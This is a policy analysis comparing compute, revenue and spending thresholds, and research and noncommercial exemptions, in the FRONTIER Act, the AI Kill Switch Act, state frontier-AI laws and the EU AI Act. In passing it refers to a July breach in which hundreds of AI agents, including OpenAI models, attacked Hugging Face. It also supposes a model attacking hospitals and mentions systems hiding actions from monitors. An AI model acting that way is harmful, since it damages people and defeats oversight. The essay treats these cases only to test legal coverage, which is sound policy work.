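Whether a threshold covers unfinished training runs matters because Commerce could order a developer to stop training. The FRONTIER Act covers an entity that has "initiated the training" of a frontier model, but defines a frontier model as one that *was* trained with more than 10^26 operations. A developer whose run hasn't yet passed that number could argue that it doesn't have a frontier model. SB 53 avoids this problem by counting the computing power that the developer "intends to use", and Congress could easily copy that wording.

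### How many models are above each line

In February 2025, *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* reported that no known model had been trained with more than 10^26 operations. Within weeks, xAI's Grok 3 had almost certainly exceeded that figure. By June 2025, Epoch AI had identified more than 30 models trained with more than 10^25 operations.

*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecasts how many AI models will exceed training compute thresholds by the end of 2028. It estimates how much computing power will exist for AI, then divides the part used for training among models of different sizes, following the pattern of 2017 to 2023. Its 90% confidence intervals are 103 to 306 models above 10^25 operations and 45 to 148 above 10^26. The central estimates are likely too low because the underlying database includes only notable models. The number of models above any fixed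 threshold also grows faster each year.

If the price of computing power stayed near its October 2026 level, the AI Kill Switch Act's threshold would fall between those two thresholds, and the number of systems above it would fall between their totals. The bill would cover far fewer companies than models, because one company can train dozens of models, and its revenue test would exclude more companies.

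If most of the models forecast to exceed 10^25 went on sale in Europe, the Commission's 36-person evaluation unit would have three to nine models per staff member. A threshold of 10^26, like the FRONTIER Act's, would roughly halve that number.

### More efficient training

One objection to all these thresholds is that developers keep finding ways to get the same abilities from less computing power. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its V3 model in December 2024 and reported that it performed about as well as leading closed models. V3 uses 37 billion weights for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which comes to about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the EU's threshold and a thirtieth of the American one.

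Heim and Koessler reply that this is gradual progress rather than a way of evading the law. A developer that wants the best possible model will use both the efficient methods and a great deal of computing power, so the most advanced models should stay above the threshold. They also think defences may improve. A model that could find serious flaws in most companies' software in 2026 might find far fewer in 2029 if the companies have used similar models to fix them.

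A training-compute threshold works well for dangers that only the most advanced models pose. It works less well for dangers that society can't easily remove, such as nerve agents, whose chemistry doesn't change. If a model above the threshold can help someone make one, a more efficient model below it will probably be able to do so a few years later.

### Computing power used after training

Another objection is that a model's abilities depend increasingly on the computing power used to run it (inference). A developer can let a model reason for an hour instead of a minute, or run a thousand copies at once, and none of this computing power counts towards any of the thresholds.

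Weil, Arnold and colleagues (2025), in their *comments on the Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, accept that a threshold based only on training compute could miss models that rely heavily on inference. But they argue that for any given amount of inference, a model with more training tends to do better, so training compute still helps identify the most capable models.

That is true, but it only concerns how models rank against each other. A legal threshold needs to identify which models are dangerous, and a smaller model that uses a lot of inference compute may be dangerous too. The breach of Hugging Face also shows that the number of agents matters, since a single agent would surely have got less far than the hundreds that worked together. Counting inference compute directly would be difficult, because a developer cannot know before release how much its customers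 will use. It would be better to add a test of what the system can do with plenty of time and many copies running.

### Size and danger

The correlation between compute and danger is especially weak for specialised models. Heim and Koessler note that AI tools for biology, such as those that predict protein structure, generally need about a hundredth of the computing power of general-purpose models. Biden's executive order had a separate threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Neither House bill has a separate threshold for such models, and the FRONTIER Act covers only models for a wide range of tasks, so it would exclude a purely biological tool of any size.

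Defenders of compute thresholds mostly concede the point and argue that laws should use them only as a first filter. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) says that they should pick out models for further scrutiny rather than feed directly into high-stakes decisions. At first sight, both House bills follow this advice, since a model's size alone would never justify an order.

But a filter makes more sense for a duty to test or report than for an emergency power. A reporting duty costs a company money every year, so it is reasonable to spare companies whose models are very unlikely to be dangerous. An emergency power costs a company almost nothing until something goes wrong. By then, officials have much better evidence of danger than the size of the training run, and a threshold can only stop them from acting on it. If a model trained with 4 × 10^25 operations started attacking hospitals,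 Commerce could not use section 8 against it.

The best argument for keeping a threshold is that it limits officials, not that it measures danger. Without one, a Secretary could threaten any company that has a chatbot. The EU gets most of the benefit of both a fixed threshold and case-by-case judgment. The Commission can designate a model below 10^25 operations as a systemic risk if its abilities or impact are equivalent to those of models above that line, considering factors such as the number of users. A provider above the line can try to show that its model is not dangerous. Congress could add a similar route for designating models below the threshold, and require officials to make a written finding about a model's abilities before using that route.

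### Changing the thresholds

Any fixed number will eventually be wrong, so it matters who can change it and in which direction.

| Law | Threshold | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | More than 10^26 operations | Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, upwards only |
| AI Kill Switch Act | More than $100 million of computing power | Secretary of Homeland Security, every year, in either direction |
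| EU AI Act | More than 10^25 operations | European Commission, in either direction |
| California's SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations | The legislature, after yearly advice from a state department |

Under the FRONTIER Act, the Under Secretary must review the threshold at least every two years and publish the conclusion. An increase takes effect no sooner than 180 days after the final rule is published and applies only to later obligations. The bill requires the Under Secretary to choose the level that best separates dangerous models from safe ones, and to take account of more efficient training. More efficient training is a reason to lower the threshold, but the bill does not allow that, so the Under Secretary could at most leave it unchanged in response.

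One good reason to raise a threshold is that some large models may prove fairly harmless, as Heim and Koessler expect regulators to learn. Another is that as chips get cheaper, the threshold will cover companies that can't easily afford to comply. The FRONTIER Act would handle both problems well. It would also reassure developers that an administration could not extend the law to small companies by regulation. But if smaller models turned out to be dangerous, Congress would have to pass another law.

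The AI Kill Switch Act, by contrast, sets no upper or lower limit. The Secretary "shall update" the definitions of covered entity and covered technology within 90 days of enactment and every year after that. In doing so, the Secretary must consider the burden on small businesses, the need to cover work that could advance AI in national security, and how capable and widely available the technology is. The Secretary may also consider "such other factors" as he or she finds relevant.

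A Secretary might try to lower the $100 million figure to $1 million, or replace it with a test of what a model can do, but the courts would probably not allow the most drastic changes. In *MCI v. AT&T* (1994), the Supreme Court held that a power to "modify" a requirement covered only moderate changes, and "update" seems no broader. A court might accept a cut from $100 million to $60 million to keep up with more efficient training, but probably not one that brought in hundreds of small companies.

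Weil and colleagues call updating perhaps the most important element of an AI policy, and criticise SB 1047's final draft for leaving it out, apart from adjustments for inflation. Their criticism is fair for the $100 million figure, but the bill would have let a state agency revise the threshold number of operations each year from 2027. They suggest ways to make a power to update less alarming, including regular reviews, public comment and a clause stating which models the law is meant to reach. Such a clause could limit any extension to the most advanced models in some field, or to those that substantially increase a named risk.

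This would improve both bills. The FRONTIER Act could allow the Under Secretary to lower the threshold for models with abilities that the department had already found dangerous in larger models. The AI Kill Switch Act could keep its annual review but limit how much the threshold may change in a year. The AI Act's instructions to the Commission also need some repair, because they list "increased hardware efficiency" as a reason to change the threshold. Heim and Koessler point out that cheaper or faster chips do not make a given number of operations more dangerous, but only increase the number of people who can afford to run them.

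## Thresholds set by revenue and spending

Most of these laws have thresholds based on a company's revenue or spending, as well as on training compute. The AI Kill Switch Act uses revenue from a particular technology, three state laws use the whole company's revenue, and the FRONTIER Act combines revenue with spending on AI development. The details matter most in the AI Kill Switch Act, because a company below its revenue threshold is not covered by the Act at all.

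### The tests as written

The U.S. House of Representatives text of the AI Kill Switch Act sets three conditions for a covered entity. The company must operate a covered technology, or a system that incorporates one. It must offer that technology to others through a hosted service, a programmatic interface or something similar. It and its affiliates (companies under common control) must together have earned at least $500 million in gross revenue "from such technology" in the preceding calendar year.

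Under the bill, the same technology must have both taken more than $100 million worth of computing power to develop and brought in $500 million in revenue. Many press reports misstate this test. Some describe it as $500 million of AI revenue in general, and others say that meeting either the revenue or the compute threshold is enough.

Three states use a simpler test, based on revenue. *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), New York's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) and Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* all define a "large frontier developer" as a frontier developer that, with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the preceding calendar year. Revenue from any source counts. Frontier developers below the threshold must still report serious incidents and publish basic facts about each new model, while those above it have additional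 duties. In Illinois, one of these additional duties resembles a licensing requirement. From 1 January 2027, a large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file.

California and New York both reached this figure by changing earlier thresholds. A California State Assembly committee analysis records that SB 53's threshold was $100 million until lawmakers raised it to answer the bill's opponents. New York's original threshold was based on spending instead. According to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), the law covered companies that had spent more than $5 million on computing power for a single frontier model and more than $100 million in total. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that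 amendments signed by Governor Kathy Hochul on 27 March brought the law into line with California's. They take effect on 1 January 2027.

The FRONTIER Act has two tiers, both of which look back over 36 months.

| Test | Money that counts | Period | A developer below the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | At least $500 million in revenue from the technology | Preceding calendar year | Is outside the Act |
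| California, New York and Illinois | More than $500 million in revenue from any source | Preceding calendar year | Still reports incidents |
| FRONTIER Act, "large" developer | More than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending | Preceding 36 months | Can still receive an emergency order |
| FRONTIER Act, "very large" developer | More than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending | Preceding 36 months | Can still receive an emergency order, but needs no licensed assessor |

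The last column shows the main difference between the two federal bills. Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act, in the text on Trahan's website, lets the Secretary of Commerce issue an emergency order to any frontier developer, even one with no revenue.

### Revenue "from such technology"

Suppose a company releases its only large model in February 2027. The AI Kill Switch Act would not cover the company during 2027, however well the model sold, because the model earned nothing in 2026. Coverage could start on 1 January 2028 at the earliest. If the model earned $45 million a month, its 2027 revenue would be $495 million, just below the threshold, and the Act would not cover the company until January 2029.

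A model can be released and withdrawn in that time. OpenAI released GPT-4.5, which it called its largest model, in February 2025 and withdrew it from its interface for software developers that July. A test based on the previous year's revenue from that model would not have covered it at any point while it was on sale there.

The words "such technology" also mean that a company cannot reach the threshold by combining revenue from several products. If a company earned $480 million from each of two separate models, neither model would meet the test, even though the company's AI revenue would total $960 million.

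The Secretary of Homeland Security could reply that the bill covers AI *systems*, not models, and that its definition of a system includes software that operates autonomously by using AI. ChatGPT as a whole arguably fits that definition, in which case putting a new model into it would update an existing technology, and revenue from earlier years would still count. This reading is reasonable, but it helps less with a model that a company sells directly to software developers under its own name.

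The Secretary could also settle the matter by rule, using a yearly update to the bill's definitions to treat a whole family of models as one technology. A court would probably accept this, since the rule would clarify an unclear phrase and cover few companies that Congress did not have in mind. But the rule would have to define which models belong to a family, and names are a poor guide because companies choose them for marketing. Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have different names but share an underlying model, while two models with consecutive numbers may have little in common. A developer near the threshold could claim to have started a new family every year.

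Congress would find it easier to count revenue from all of a company's covered technologies together. That would still leave a newcomer uncovered in its first year, when its controls are least tested. The bill could address this by applying the threshold to the previous 12 months and rechecking every month, as the FRONTIER Act does with its 36-month period.

### The models in the July breach

GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that attacked Hugging Face, had no revenue in 2025 because it came out in 2026. The other, the unreleased research model, had no revenue in any year. If the AI Kill Switch Act had been in force in July and a court had applied the revenue test to each model separately, neither would have made OpenAI a covered entity.

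Treating a model family as one technology would help cover GPT-5.6 Sol, since earlier GPT models earned far more than $500 million in 2025. It would help less in covering the research model, which OpenAI could describe as a separate project that it had never offered to anybody.

There is a better argument for covering both. The revenue test decides whether a *company* is a covered entity. The duty to maintain shutdown controls then applies to "a covered technology of such covered entity", and the definition of covered technology depends only on the cost of the computing power used to develop it. On this reading, OpenAI could qualify through one older system and would then have to be able to stop every system whose computing power cost enough, including new and unreleased ones. The emergency power also refers to the "covered entity at issue" and does not require the system in the incident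 to have earned anything.

OpenAI would answer that this makes the second condition pointless, because Congress would hardly have limited the Act to companies that offer their technology to others if it also covered technology those companies kept to themselves. But the condition would still exclude companies that use AI only internally, while covering everything large at a company that sells AI. The text slightly favours the government on this point.

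Even then, OpenAI would need at least one system with both high enough spending and high enough sales. If ChatGPT counts as a single system, it easily meets both tests. If each model counts separately, it is less certain that any one model does, because small models are cheap to run and can attract the most customers, while the largest are slow and expensive and may sell poorly. Only OpenAI has the figures needed to find out.

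Commerce could use section 8 of the FRONTIER Act against an OpenAI model regardless of the company's sales, as long as the model was above the compute threshold and Commerce determined that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

### Which revenue comes from a model

A subscription often gives access to several models, and software may select one for each question. The company then has to divide the subscription fee among the models, and the method it uses can determine who is covered. Suppose a service earns $900 million a year from two models, A and B. Model A answers 70% of the questions but uses only 40% of the computing power. Dividing the revenue by questions gives A $630 million and B $270 million, while dividing it by computing power gives A $360 million and B $540 million. Each method puts a different model over the threshold, and the bill does not specify which method to use.

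AI revenue is harder to measure when a company sells AI as part of a bundle. In January 2025, Microsoft added its Copilot assistant to its personal Microsoft 365 subscriptions and raised the price by $3 a month. One could count only the $3 as AI revenue, or count a share of the whole fee, since some customers might have cancelled if Word had no AI.

The test is hardest to apply when a company gives its AI away and earns money from advertising. Meta said in May 2025 that its assistant, Meta AI, had a billion monthly users, few of whom paid for it. Since December 2025, Meta has used people's conversations with the assistant in most countries to help choose the adverts and posts it shows them elsewhere in its apps. If somebody asks Meta AI about hiking and then clks on an advert for boots in Instagram, part of what the advertiser pays Meta arguably comes from the AI. Nobody outside Meta could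 work out how much, and Meta itself would have to estimate what the person would have clicked on otherwise.

A narrow rule could count revenue only from adverts shown inside the AI service. Auditors could easily check that revenue, but the rule might leave out a company whose AI has a billion users. A broad rule that counted revenue from every advert the AI had influenced might include most of Meta's revenue. The better solution is to stop using revenue to measure how much a free service matters. The bill could cover a system with either $500 million in revenue or, for example, 50 million monthly users.

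Amazon and Google sell access to Anthropic's models through their cloud services. If a customer pays Amazon $100 and Amazon keeps $20, the bill does not specify whether Anthropic's gross revenue is $100 or $80. Amazon may itself be a covered entity, since it runs the model, offers it to others and earns money from it.

A software company that has never trained a large model might also be covered. The AI Kill Switch Act applies to a company that "operates a system that incorporates such technology", which describes the maker of a coding assistant built on Claude. If the assistant earned $500 million, its maker could have to maintain shutdown controls, although it could cut off only its own customers. The state laws work differently. *More on SB 53*, a critical essay written while California's bill was pending, points out that a large company can stay out of the "large frontier developer" category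 by licensing and customising somebody else's model.

SB 53 contains three criteria that are useful for comparing these tests. In its yearly advice on the law's definitions, California's Department of Technology must consider whether developers can tell in advance that the law will cover them, how simple it is to find out, and whether outsiders can check. Company-wide revenue does well on all three because listed companies publish it and auditors examine it. Revenue from one technology does badly because published accounts don't normally show it and it depends on the company's own choices.

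### Companies that spend but do not sell

Spending tests can cover a developer that has not sold anything yet. Safe Superintelligence, which OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever co-founded in 2024, had raised about $3 billion by late 2025 and had no product on sale. Such a company would fall outside the AI Kill Switch Act, however powerful its model became, and would not count as a large frontier developer in California, New York or Illinois.

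The FRONTIER Act's thresholds require revenue as well as spending, which partly defeats the purpose of measuring spending. King notes that a research venture could spend well over $10 billion before earning anything and still not count as "very large". It would not even count as "large" while its revenue was $50 million or less. Commerce could send it an emergency order, but might not know one was needed. The company would have no licensed assessor to report a danger, and would not have to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks.

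King suggests that either high revenue or high spending should be enough to make a developer "very large". This would cover developers that spend heavily but have little revenue, but it would also cover any frontier developer with $5 billion in revenue. A supermarket chain with that much revenue that spent $300 million training one model would need a licensed assessor to review it every six months. Keeping only the spending condition would be simpler. A company that has spent $10 billion on AI can afford an assessor even if it has no customers.

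Spending can also be hard to measure. The FRONTIER Act counts money "attributable to" developing, training, fine-tuning, modifying, securing or evaluating AI. It does not mention running a finished model for customers, so a company that uses the same chips for training and for serving customers would have to split their cost. Spending counts regardless of its accounting treatment, so a $4 billion purchase of chips for training would apparently count in full as soon as the company paid or owed the money, rather than gradually over the life of the chips. The definition also covers every kind of AI, so if a carmaker trained a frontier model, its spending on self-driving research would count towards the $1 billion.

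The FRONTIER Act would apply its $10 billion spending condition on the first day of every month, counting spending over the previous three years. A fast-growing developer that spent $1 billion a month would therefore meet the condition within a year. The three-year period mainly keeps a company from losing its covered status after one year of low spending.

### How six companies would fare

The table below applies each test as if it were in force in December 2026, so the preceding calendar year is 2025. It assumes that each company has trained a large enough model. For the AI Kill Switch Act, it combines revenue from all of a company's models.

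Reuters, citing The Information, reported that OpenAI had about $4.3 billion in revenue and spent $6.7 billion on research and development in the first half of 2025. Anthropic said that its revenue run rate was about $1 billion at the start of 2025 and over $5 billion by August. Alphabet, which owns Google, reported total revenue of about $403 billion for 2025, and Meta reported about $201 billion. According to Bloomberg, xAI, which now belongs to SpaceX, had revenue of $107 million in the third quarter of 2025 and used $7.8 billion in cash over the first nine months.

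| Company | AI Kill Switch Act: $500 million from the technology | State laws: $500 million from any source | FRONTIER Act: "very large" |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | Very likely; three-year spending unknown |
| Alphabet | Very likely; revenue from Gemini unknown | Yes | Very likely; AI share of spending unknown |
| Meta | Unknown; depends on how advertising counts | Yes | Very likely; AI share of spending unknown |
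| xAI | Possibly not | Yes, with affiliates | Probably, with affiliates |
| Safe Superintelligence | No | No | No |

For xAI, four quarters at $107 million would come to $428 million, so the AI Kill Switch Act might not have covered one of the best-known AI developers in 2026. That could change if the Secretary counted part of the subscription revenue of X, the social network, because some of its paid plans include more use of xAI's Grok models. Affiliates add little to the total because SpaceX's income from rockets and satellites does not come from Grok, although that income counts in full under the state laws.

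The "very large" results for Alphabet and Meta are fairly certain, even without a separate figure for AI spending. In 2024 alone, Alphabet spent $49 billion on research and development and Meta spent $44 billion. AI would have to be a very small part of that spending for either company to have spent less than $10 billion on AI over three years.

### Regulating the company or the model

Revenue and spending tests usually exempt small companies. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue for a larger role for these tests. They want a frontier AI law to apply to companies based on the characteristics of the company rather than those of a particular model. Their example is a law covering anyone who spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one.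 Counting planned spending avoids the delay in the AI Kill Switch Act, because the law could cover a company before it releases anything.

Part of Ball and Ramakrishnan's case is that some dangers do not come from a single model. A company might let a foreign government steal a powerful training method, or hire somebody who sabotages its safety systems. Two models can also be more dangerous together. Ball and Ramakrishnan imagine a very capable agent with no secret knowledge of biological weapons, and a much weaker model that has such knowledge. A law that treated each model separately might not cover the risk of connecting them. They compare AI developers to banks, where a failure in the firm's procedures can suddenly make a safe product risky. By contrast, what a drug manufacturer does after a medicine leaves the factory seldom makes that medicine more dangerous.

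They also point out that it is often unclear what counts as a new model, because developers fine-tune existing models, combine them and connect them to other software. A law that applies to each new model has to say which of these changes matter. A law that applies to the company can instead require regular reports on everything the company is building. This is a strong argument against the words "such technology" in the AI Kill Switch Act. The Act regulates companies, but it links revenue to a particular technology, which brings back the question that a company-based test should avoid.

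They also argue that a spending threshold should need less frequent revision, because the group of companies at the frontier changes more slowly than the technology. That is probably true of the companies themselves, but less true of their spending. A $1 billion threshold that selected the five to ten leading American developers in 2025 could cover many more a few years later, simply because AI development costs more.

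*Regulating the AI Frontier*, from CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, sets out the rival case for compute thresholds, which largely matches Heim and Koessler's. If a high compute threshold already spares small developers, a law may not need a separate revenue test. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that a mixed test could be a sensible intermediate step. It might cover, for example, companies that have trained a model using more than 10^26 operations and spend at least a certain amount each year. The FRONTIER Act's tiers follow this pattern.

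*More on SB 53* objects to revenue thresholds because they give a company just below $500 million a reason to stop growing, or to delay a sale until January, much as some French firms avoid hiring a fiftieth employee because extra rules then apply. The essay also says that about 9,100 American companies, including banks, hospitals and retailers, had sales above $500 million in 2024. That number overstates the problem, because only a company that trains its own frontier model would have any duties, and the essay expects nearly all of the others to license one. The incentive to stay small is also probably weak for an AI developer that needs billions of dollars from investors who expect fast growth.

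Its safety objection, that a model trained with 10^26 operations "doesn't become safer because a lean startup trained it," is harder to answer. Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that a law covering only the biggest companies would not be enough if dangerous abilities spread to models well behind the frontier, and they write that "we do not have any very good answer" on how to regulate other companies. They still think the biggest companies would need separate rules, because new dangers would tend to appear at those companies first.

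The strength of this objection depends on what the law requires. Ball and Ramakrishnan are mostly concerned with continuing duties, such as disclosure and risk management, whose cost can seriously burden a small company. As with compute thresholds, the case for exempting small developers from an emergency power is much weaker. The FRONTIER Act rightly uses financial thresholds to decide who needs audits and assessors, but not who can receive an emergency order.

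Congress could divide the AI Kill Switch Act in the same way, keeping a revenue test for the duty to maintain shutdown controls but removing it from the emergency power. A small developer might then receive an emergency order without having been required to build special controls. If its system runs on a few hundred rented machines, however, it can usually comply by turning them off.

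## Exemptions for personal, academic and noncommercial use

The U.S. House text of the AI Kill Switch Act exempts any entity that operates a covered technology, or makes one available to a third party, "for personal, academic, or non-commercial utilization only", regardless of the model's size. The FRONTIER Act has no such exemption, so the Commerce Department could send an emergency order to a university or charity that trained a large enough model.

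### Whose use counts

Suppose a company sells an AI companion for $20 a month, forbids customers to use it for work, and earns $600 million a year from it. An exemption for personal use would apply to the company if it depends on the customers' use, which is personal, but not if it depends on the company's own purpose, which is commercial.

The grammar slightly favours reading the "use" as the customers' use, because when a company makes something available to a third party "for" some use, the user is normally the third party. Courts also try to give every provision some effect, and an exemption based on the operator's purpose would have almost no effect. An operator with no commercial purpose would hardly ever take in $500 million from its system, so the revenue test would already exclude it.

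Basing the exemption on customers' use would lead to strange results. A tutoring service sold only to universities could be "academic", and a model sold only to the Pentagon could be "non-commercial", because an army is not a business. Either system could hide its actions from a monitor as easily as one sold to banks. A court would probably look at the operator's purpose instead, especially since the exemption would still have some effect on that reading, by limiting later rules.

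Congress could settle this by defining "noncommercial". The widely used Creative Commons licences, for example, treat a use as noncommercial if it is not mainly aimed at commercial advantage or payment. Applying that test to the operator would exempt a university but not the companion company.

The bill exempts whole entities, so an order to a covered company could cut off all its users, including academic and personal ones. Anadolu Agency instead describes the bill as exempting personal, academic and noncommercial *uses*. That would be a different rule, under which an order against ChatGPT might have to let professors keep using it.

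### What "only" excludes

On a strict reading, a single commercial use ends the exemption. If a university let a drug company pay to run one project on its model, the university would no longer be operating the model for academic use only. If a customer secretly broke a ban on commercial use, the exemption would probably still apply, because the operator would still be offering the model for exempt purposes. But an operator that knew half its users were using the model for work could hardly rely on a ban in its terms of service to keep the exemption.

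The wording could also exempt far too much, because it applies to any entity that operates "a" covered technology for exempt purposes only. Suppose a company with a popular commercial chatbot also gives universities a separate large model, strictly for research. Read literally, the exemption would cover the whole company, including its chatbot, because of the research model. A court would almost certainly reject this reading, since it would let any large developer escape the Act by donating one model. Exempting an entity only "to the extent" that its use is academic or noncommercial would still be safer.

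### What the exemption adds to the revenue test

The exemption currently has very little effect. Bhargava told TechTarget that few companies will reach the $500 million threshold, and no university earns close to that much from an AI model.

A large nonprofit laboratory may be an exception. Nonprofits normally record grants and donations as revenue, so if donors gave a laboratory $500 million to run a model for science, the Secretary of Homeland Security could argue that this was revenue "from such technology". The exemption would then protect the laboratory.

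The exemption would matter more if the revenue threshold fell. The Secretary must update the definition of a covered entity every year, but the bill makes this power subject to the exemption, so the Secretary could not remove that protection by rule. If a future Secretary cut the threshold to $5 million, and the courts allowed it, a university running a model purely for research would still be exempt. The Secretary could try to define "academic" narrowly, but judges would decide for themselves what the word means.

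### Six hard examples

The table assumes that each model is above the compute thresholds and is general enough to count under the FRONTIER Act.

| Operator | Does the exemption apply? | Does the AI Kill Switch Act cover it? | Could Commerce issue a FRONTIER Act order? |
|---|---|---|---|
| University running a model for its own researchers | Yes | No | Yes |
| Commercial company that a nonprofit controls | No | Yes, with enough revenue | Yes |
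| Company offering a free chatbot to gain market share | Probably not | No, while the chatbot earns too little | Yes |
| Federal laboratory | Probably | No | Not over lawful federal activity |
| Company using an unreleased model only internally | No | No, if it offers no other covered system | Yes |
| Publisher of downloadable weights | Depends on its purpose | Probably not, unless it also hosts the model | Yes |

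**Universities** seldom have enough computing power to need an exemption. A university running 1,000 H100 chips constantly at 40% of their top speed would take just over four years to use $100 million worth of computing power at the October 2026 rental price, and about eight years to reach 10^26 operations. It could reach either amount much faster if a company or the government lent it computers.

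Under the FRONTIER Act, such a university would be a frontier developer. The summary from Rep. Trahan's office defines that term as "any entity operating in interstate or foreign commerce" that has trained a frontier model or begun to. The university would probably lose if it argued that teaching and research are not commerce, because the Supreme Court treated a nonprofit summer camp as taking part in interstate commerce in *Camps Newfound/Owatonna v. Town of Harrison* (1997). Few universities spend the $1 billion on AI that would make them "large" developers, so the university's ordinary duties would be fairly light. It would mainly have to report serious incidents and publish a report when it released a model.

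Nonprofit control does not make a company's product noncommercial. The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, controls the company that sells ChatGPT, but the company operates ChatGPT commercially. If the foundation itself ran a large model only for medical research, it could be exempt even though its company was not. The Act counts affiliates' revenue together, but it does not consider affiliates when applying the exemption. A company might be tempted to create a nonprofit for this reason.

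A free chatbot is commercial in the ordinary sense if its owner hopes to charge for it later. The owner could claim the exemption only if a court looked at the users' purposes and the owner kept people from using the chatbot at work, which would make it harder to gain market share. For now the dispute would rarely matter, because a chatbot that earns nothing fails the revenue test and so isn't covered anyway. It would matter a great deal if Congress or the Secretary covered popular free services by counting users instead of revenue.

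Government laboratories may reach these thresholds before universities. In October 2025, the US Department of Energy announced plans for a machine with 10,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips at Argonne National Laboratory. If each chip is a little over twice as fast as an H100, that machine could do 10^26 operations in four or five months.

Neither bill specifies whether an "entity" includes a federal agency. If it does, the AI Kill Switch Act would probably treat a federal laboratory's work as noncommercial, even nuclear weapons design. The FRONTIER Act excludes lawful federal activity from its definition of catastrophic risk. Private contractors run most of the national laboratories, but their work for the Department of Energy would probably count as federal activity. The act has no equivalent exclusion for state laboratories.

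Even without either bill, the president can tell a federal laboratory to stop running a model, so the gap is serious mainly when the president wants the model to keep running.

### Models used only inside a company

A hedge fund that trained a $300 million model to trade shares could not use the exemption, because trading for profit is commercial. The revenue test might not help it either, since the Secretary could argue that the fund's trading gains were revenue from the technology. But the AI Kill Switch Act would still not cover the fund, because the fund does not offer the model to a third party through an interface or hosted service.

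The fund's protection would be less secure than a university's because it depends on the definition of a covered entity, which includes only those that offer the model to others. The Secretary can update that definition, but the exemption limits the power to do so. A court might well find that removing the requirement to offer the model went beyond an "update". The Secretary could reply that the exemption protects an entity that operates *or* offers a system for academic use, and that Congress would have had no reason to protect those who only operate one unless a later rule might cover them.

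The bill does not define "third party" or require a minimum number of them, so offering a model to only a small group of organisations, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5, would be enough. If the hedge fund shared its model with a sister company, a court would probably not treat that company as a third party, because the bill groups affiliates together when it counts revenue.

If a developer sells other AI systems, the government can reasonably argue that once one product brings the company under the Act, the Act applies to all its large systems, including unreleased ones. The July breach showed that unreleased models can also be dangerous. Broadband Breakfast lists whether the bill would cover an incident like the one at Hugging Face as an open question. Congress could settle this by covering any system that a covered entity operates, whether or not outsiders can use it.

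The FRONTIER Act text on Trahan's website would allow orders against internal use. It would also require large developers to send the government a summary of the catastrophic risks from their internal use, normally every three months. The hedge fund would not have to do this unless it spent much more on AI. But it would still have to report a loss of control, and Commerce could then restrict the model.

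### Models that anyone can download

A company that only publishes model weights is probably outside the AI Kill Switch Act, whatever its licence allows. The Act covers an entity only if it offers its technology through "a programmatic interface, hosted service, or other similar mechanism". Users of an interface or hosted service send requests to a model on someone else's computers. People who download the weights run the model themselves, so a download does not seem to be a "similar mechanism".

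A cloud company that hosts the published model and earns $500 million from it could be the covered entity. This is sensible because the company, unlike the publisher, can switch off its own copy.

When updating the definitions, the Secretary must consider how companies make model weights available, and might try to add downloads. A publisher cannot stop inference on other people's computers, so requiring it to have that ability would effectively ban publishing covered models. To avoid this, the rule would have to apply only to copies that the publisher controls.

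A rule covering downloads would also give publishers a reason to use research-only licences to claim the exemption. Such a licence does not ensure that only researchers get the weights. In February 2023, Meta gave approved researchers the weights of its first LLaMA models under a noncommercial licence, and within about a week somebody had posted them on a public forum. Those models were far too small for either House bill to cover, but a larger model could leak in the same way.

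The FRONTIER Act clearly covers publishing weights, because it defines deployment to include making a model available for others to modify or copy. An emergency order could stop a developer from publishing a model, or from helping others use a published one. But it would not bind someone unconnected to the developer who had downloaded the weights and worked alone.

### How the European Union and New York draw the line

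The EU's AI Act treats research and personal use separately. It excludes AI models and systems developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. The exclusion depends on their purpose, not on whether their owner makes a profit, so a drug company's research model could qualify. It applies to each model individually, so one donated research model would not exempt a whole company.

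The AI Act's personal-use exemption covers only individuals who use a system for purely personal, non-professional purposes. The company that supplies the system keeps all its duties. A similar rule in the AI Kill Switch Act would remove most of the doubt about the $20 companion.

The EU exempts providers of open-source models from some documentation requirements and, if they are foreign, from appointing an EU representative, unless the model poses a systemic risk. The Commission can still restrict or withdraw an open model under Article 93. Under the Commission's guidelines, models whose licences allow only research or noncommercial use do not qualify for these exemptions, because such licences are not truly open. A research-only licence could therefore help a developer under the American bill but disqualify it from the exemptions in the EU.

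An explanatory passage in the AI Act gives some relief for models that a company uses only internally, if they are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. But it adds that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties, so the most powerful internal models are the least likely to benefit.

New York has a narrower exemption in a law that covers disclosure and incident reporting rather than shutdowns. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* shows that the legislature repealed and replaced the 2025 wording.

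Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* summarises the Act's exemption as covering accredited colleges and universities engaged in academic research. The statute (New York State Senate, *Section 1426 Exceptions*, 2026) also requires the institution to be "in New York state", and exempts it only "to the extent" that it is engaging in academic research "regarding artificial intelligence models".

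A university in Massachusetts therefore gets no exemption if the law otherwise applies to it. A New York professor who uses a large model to study cancer may not get one either, since that is not obviously research about AI models. But a New York university that takes on one commercial project would keep its protection for everything else, whereas it might lose that protection under the AI Kill Switch Act because of the word "only".

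New York also exempts Empire AI, a consortium that gives researchers access to shared computers, and does not limit the exemption to academic work. amNewYork's *AI Research and Investment Face Regulatory Headwinds if RAISE Act Becomes Law*, an opinion piece against the original bill, describes the consortium as a public–private partnership. If a private partner used the consortium to develop a commercial model, Empire AI would still be exempt, though the partner might have duties of its own.

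### Whether research should be exempt

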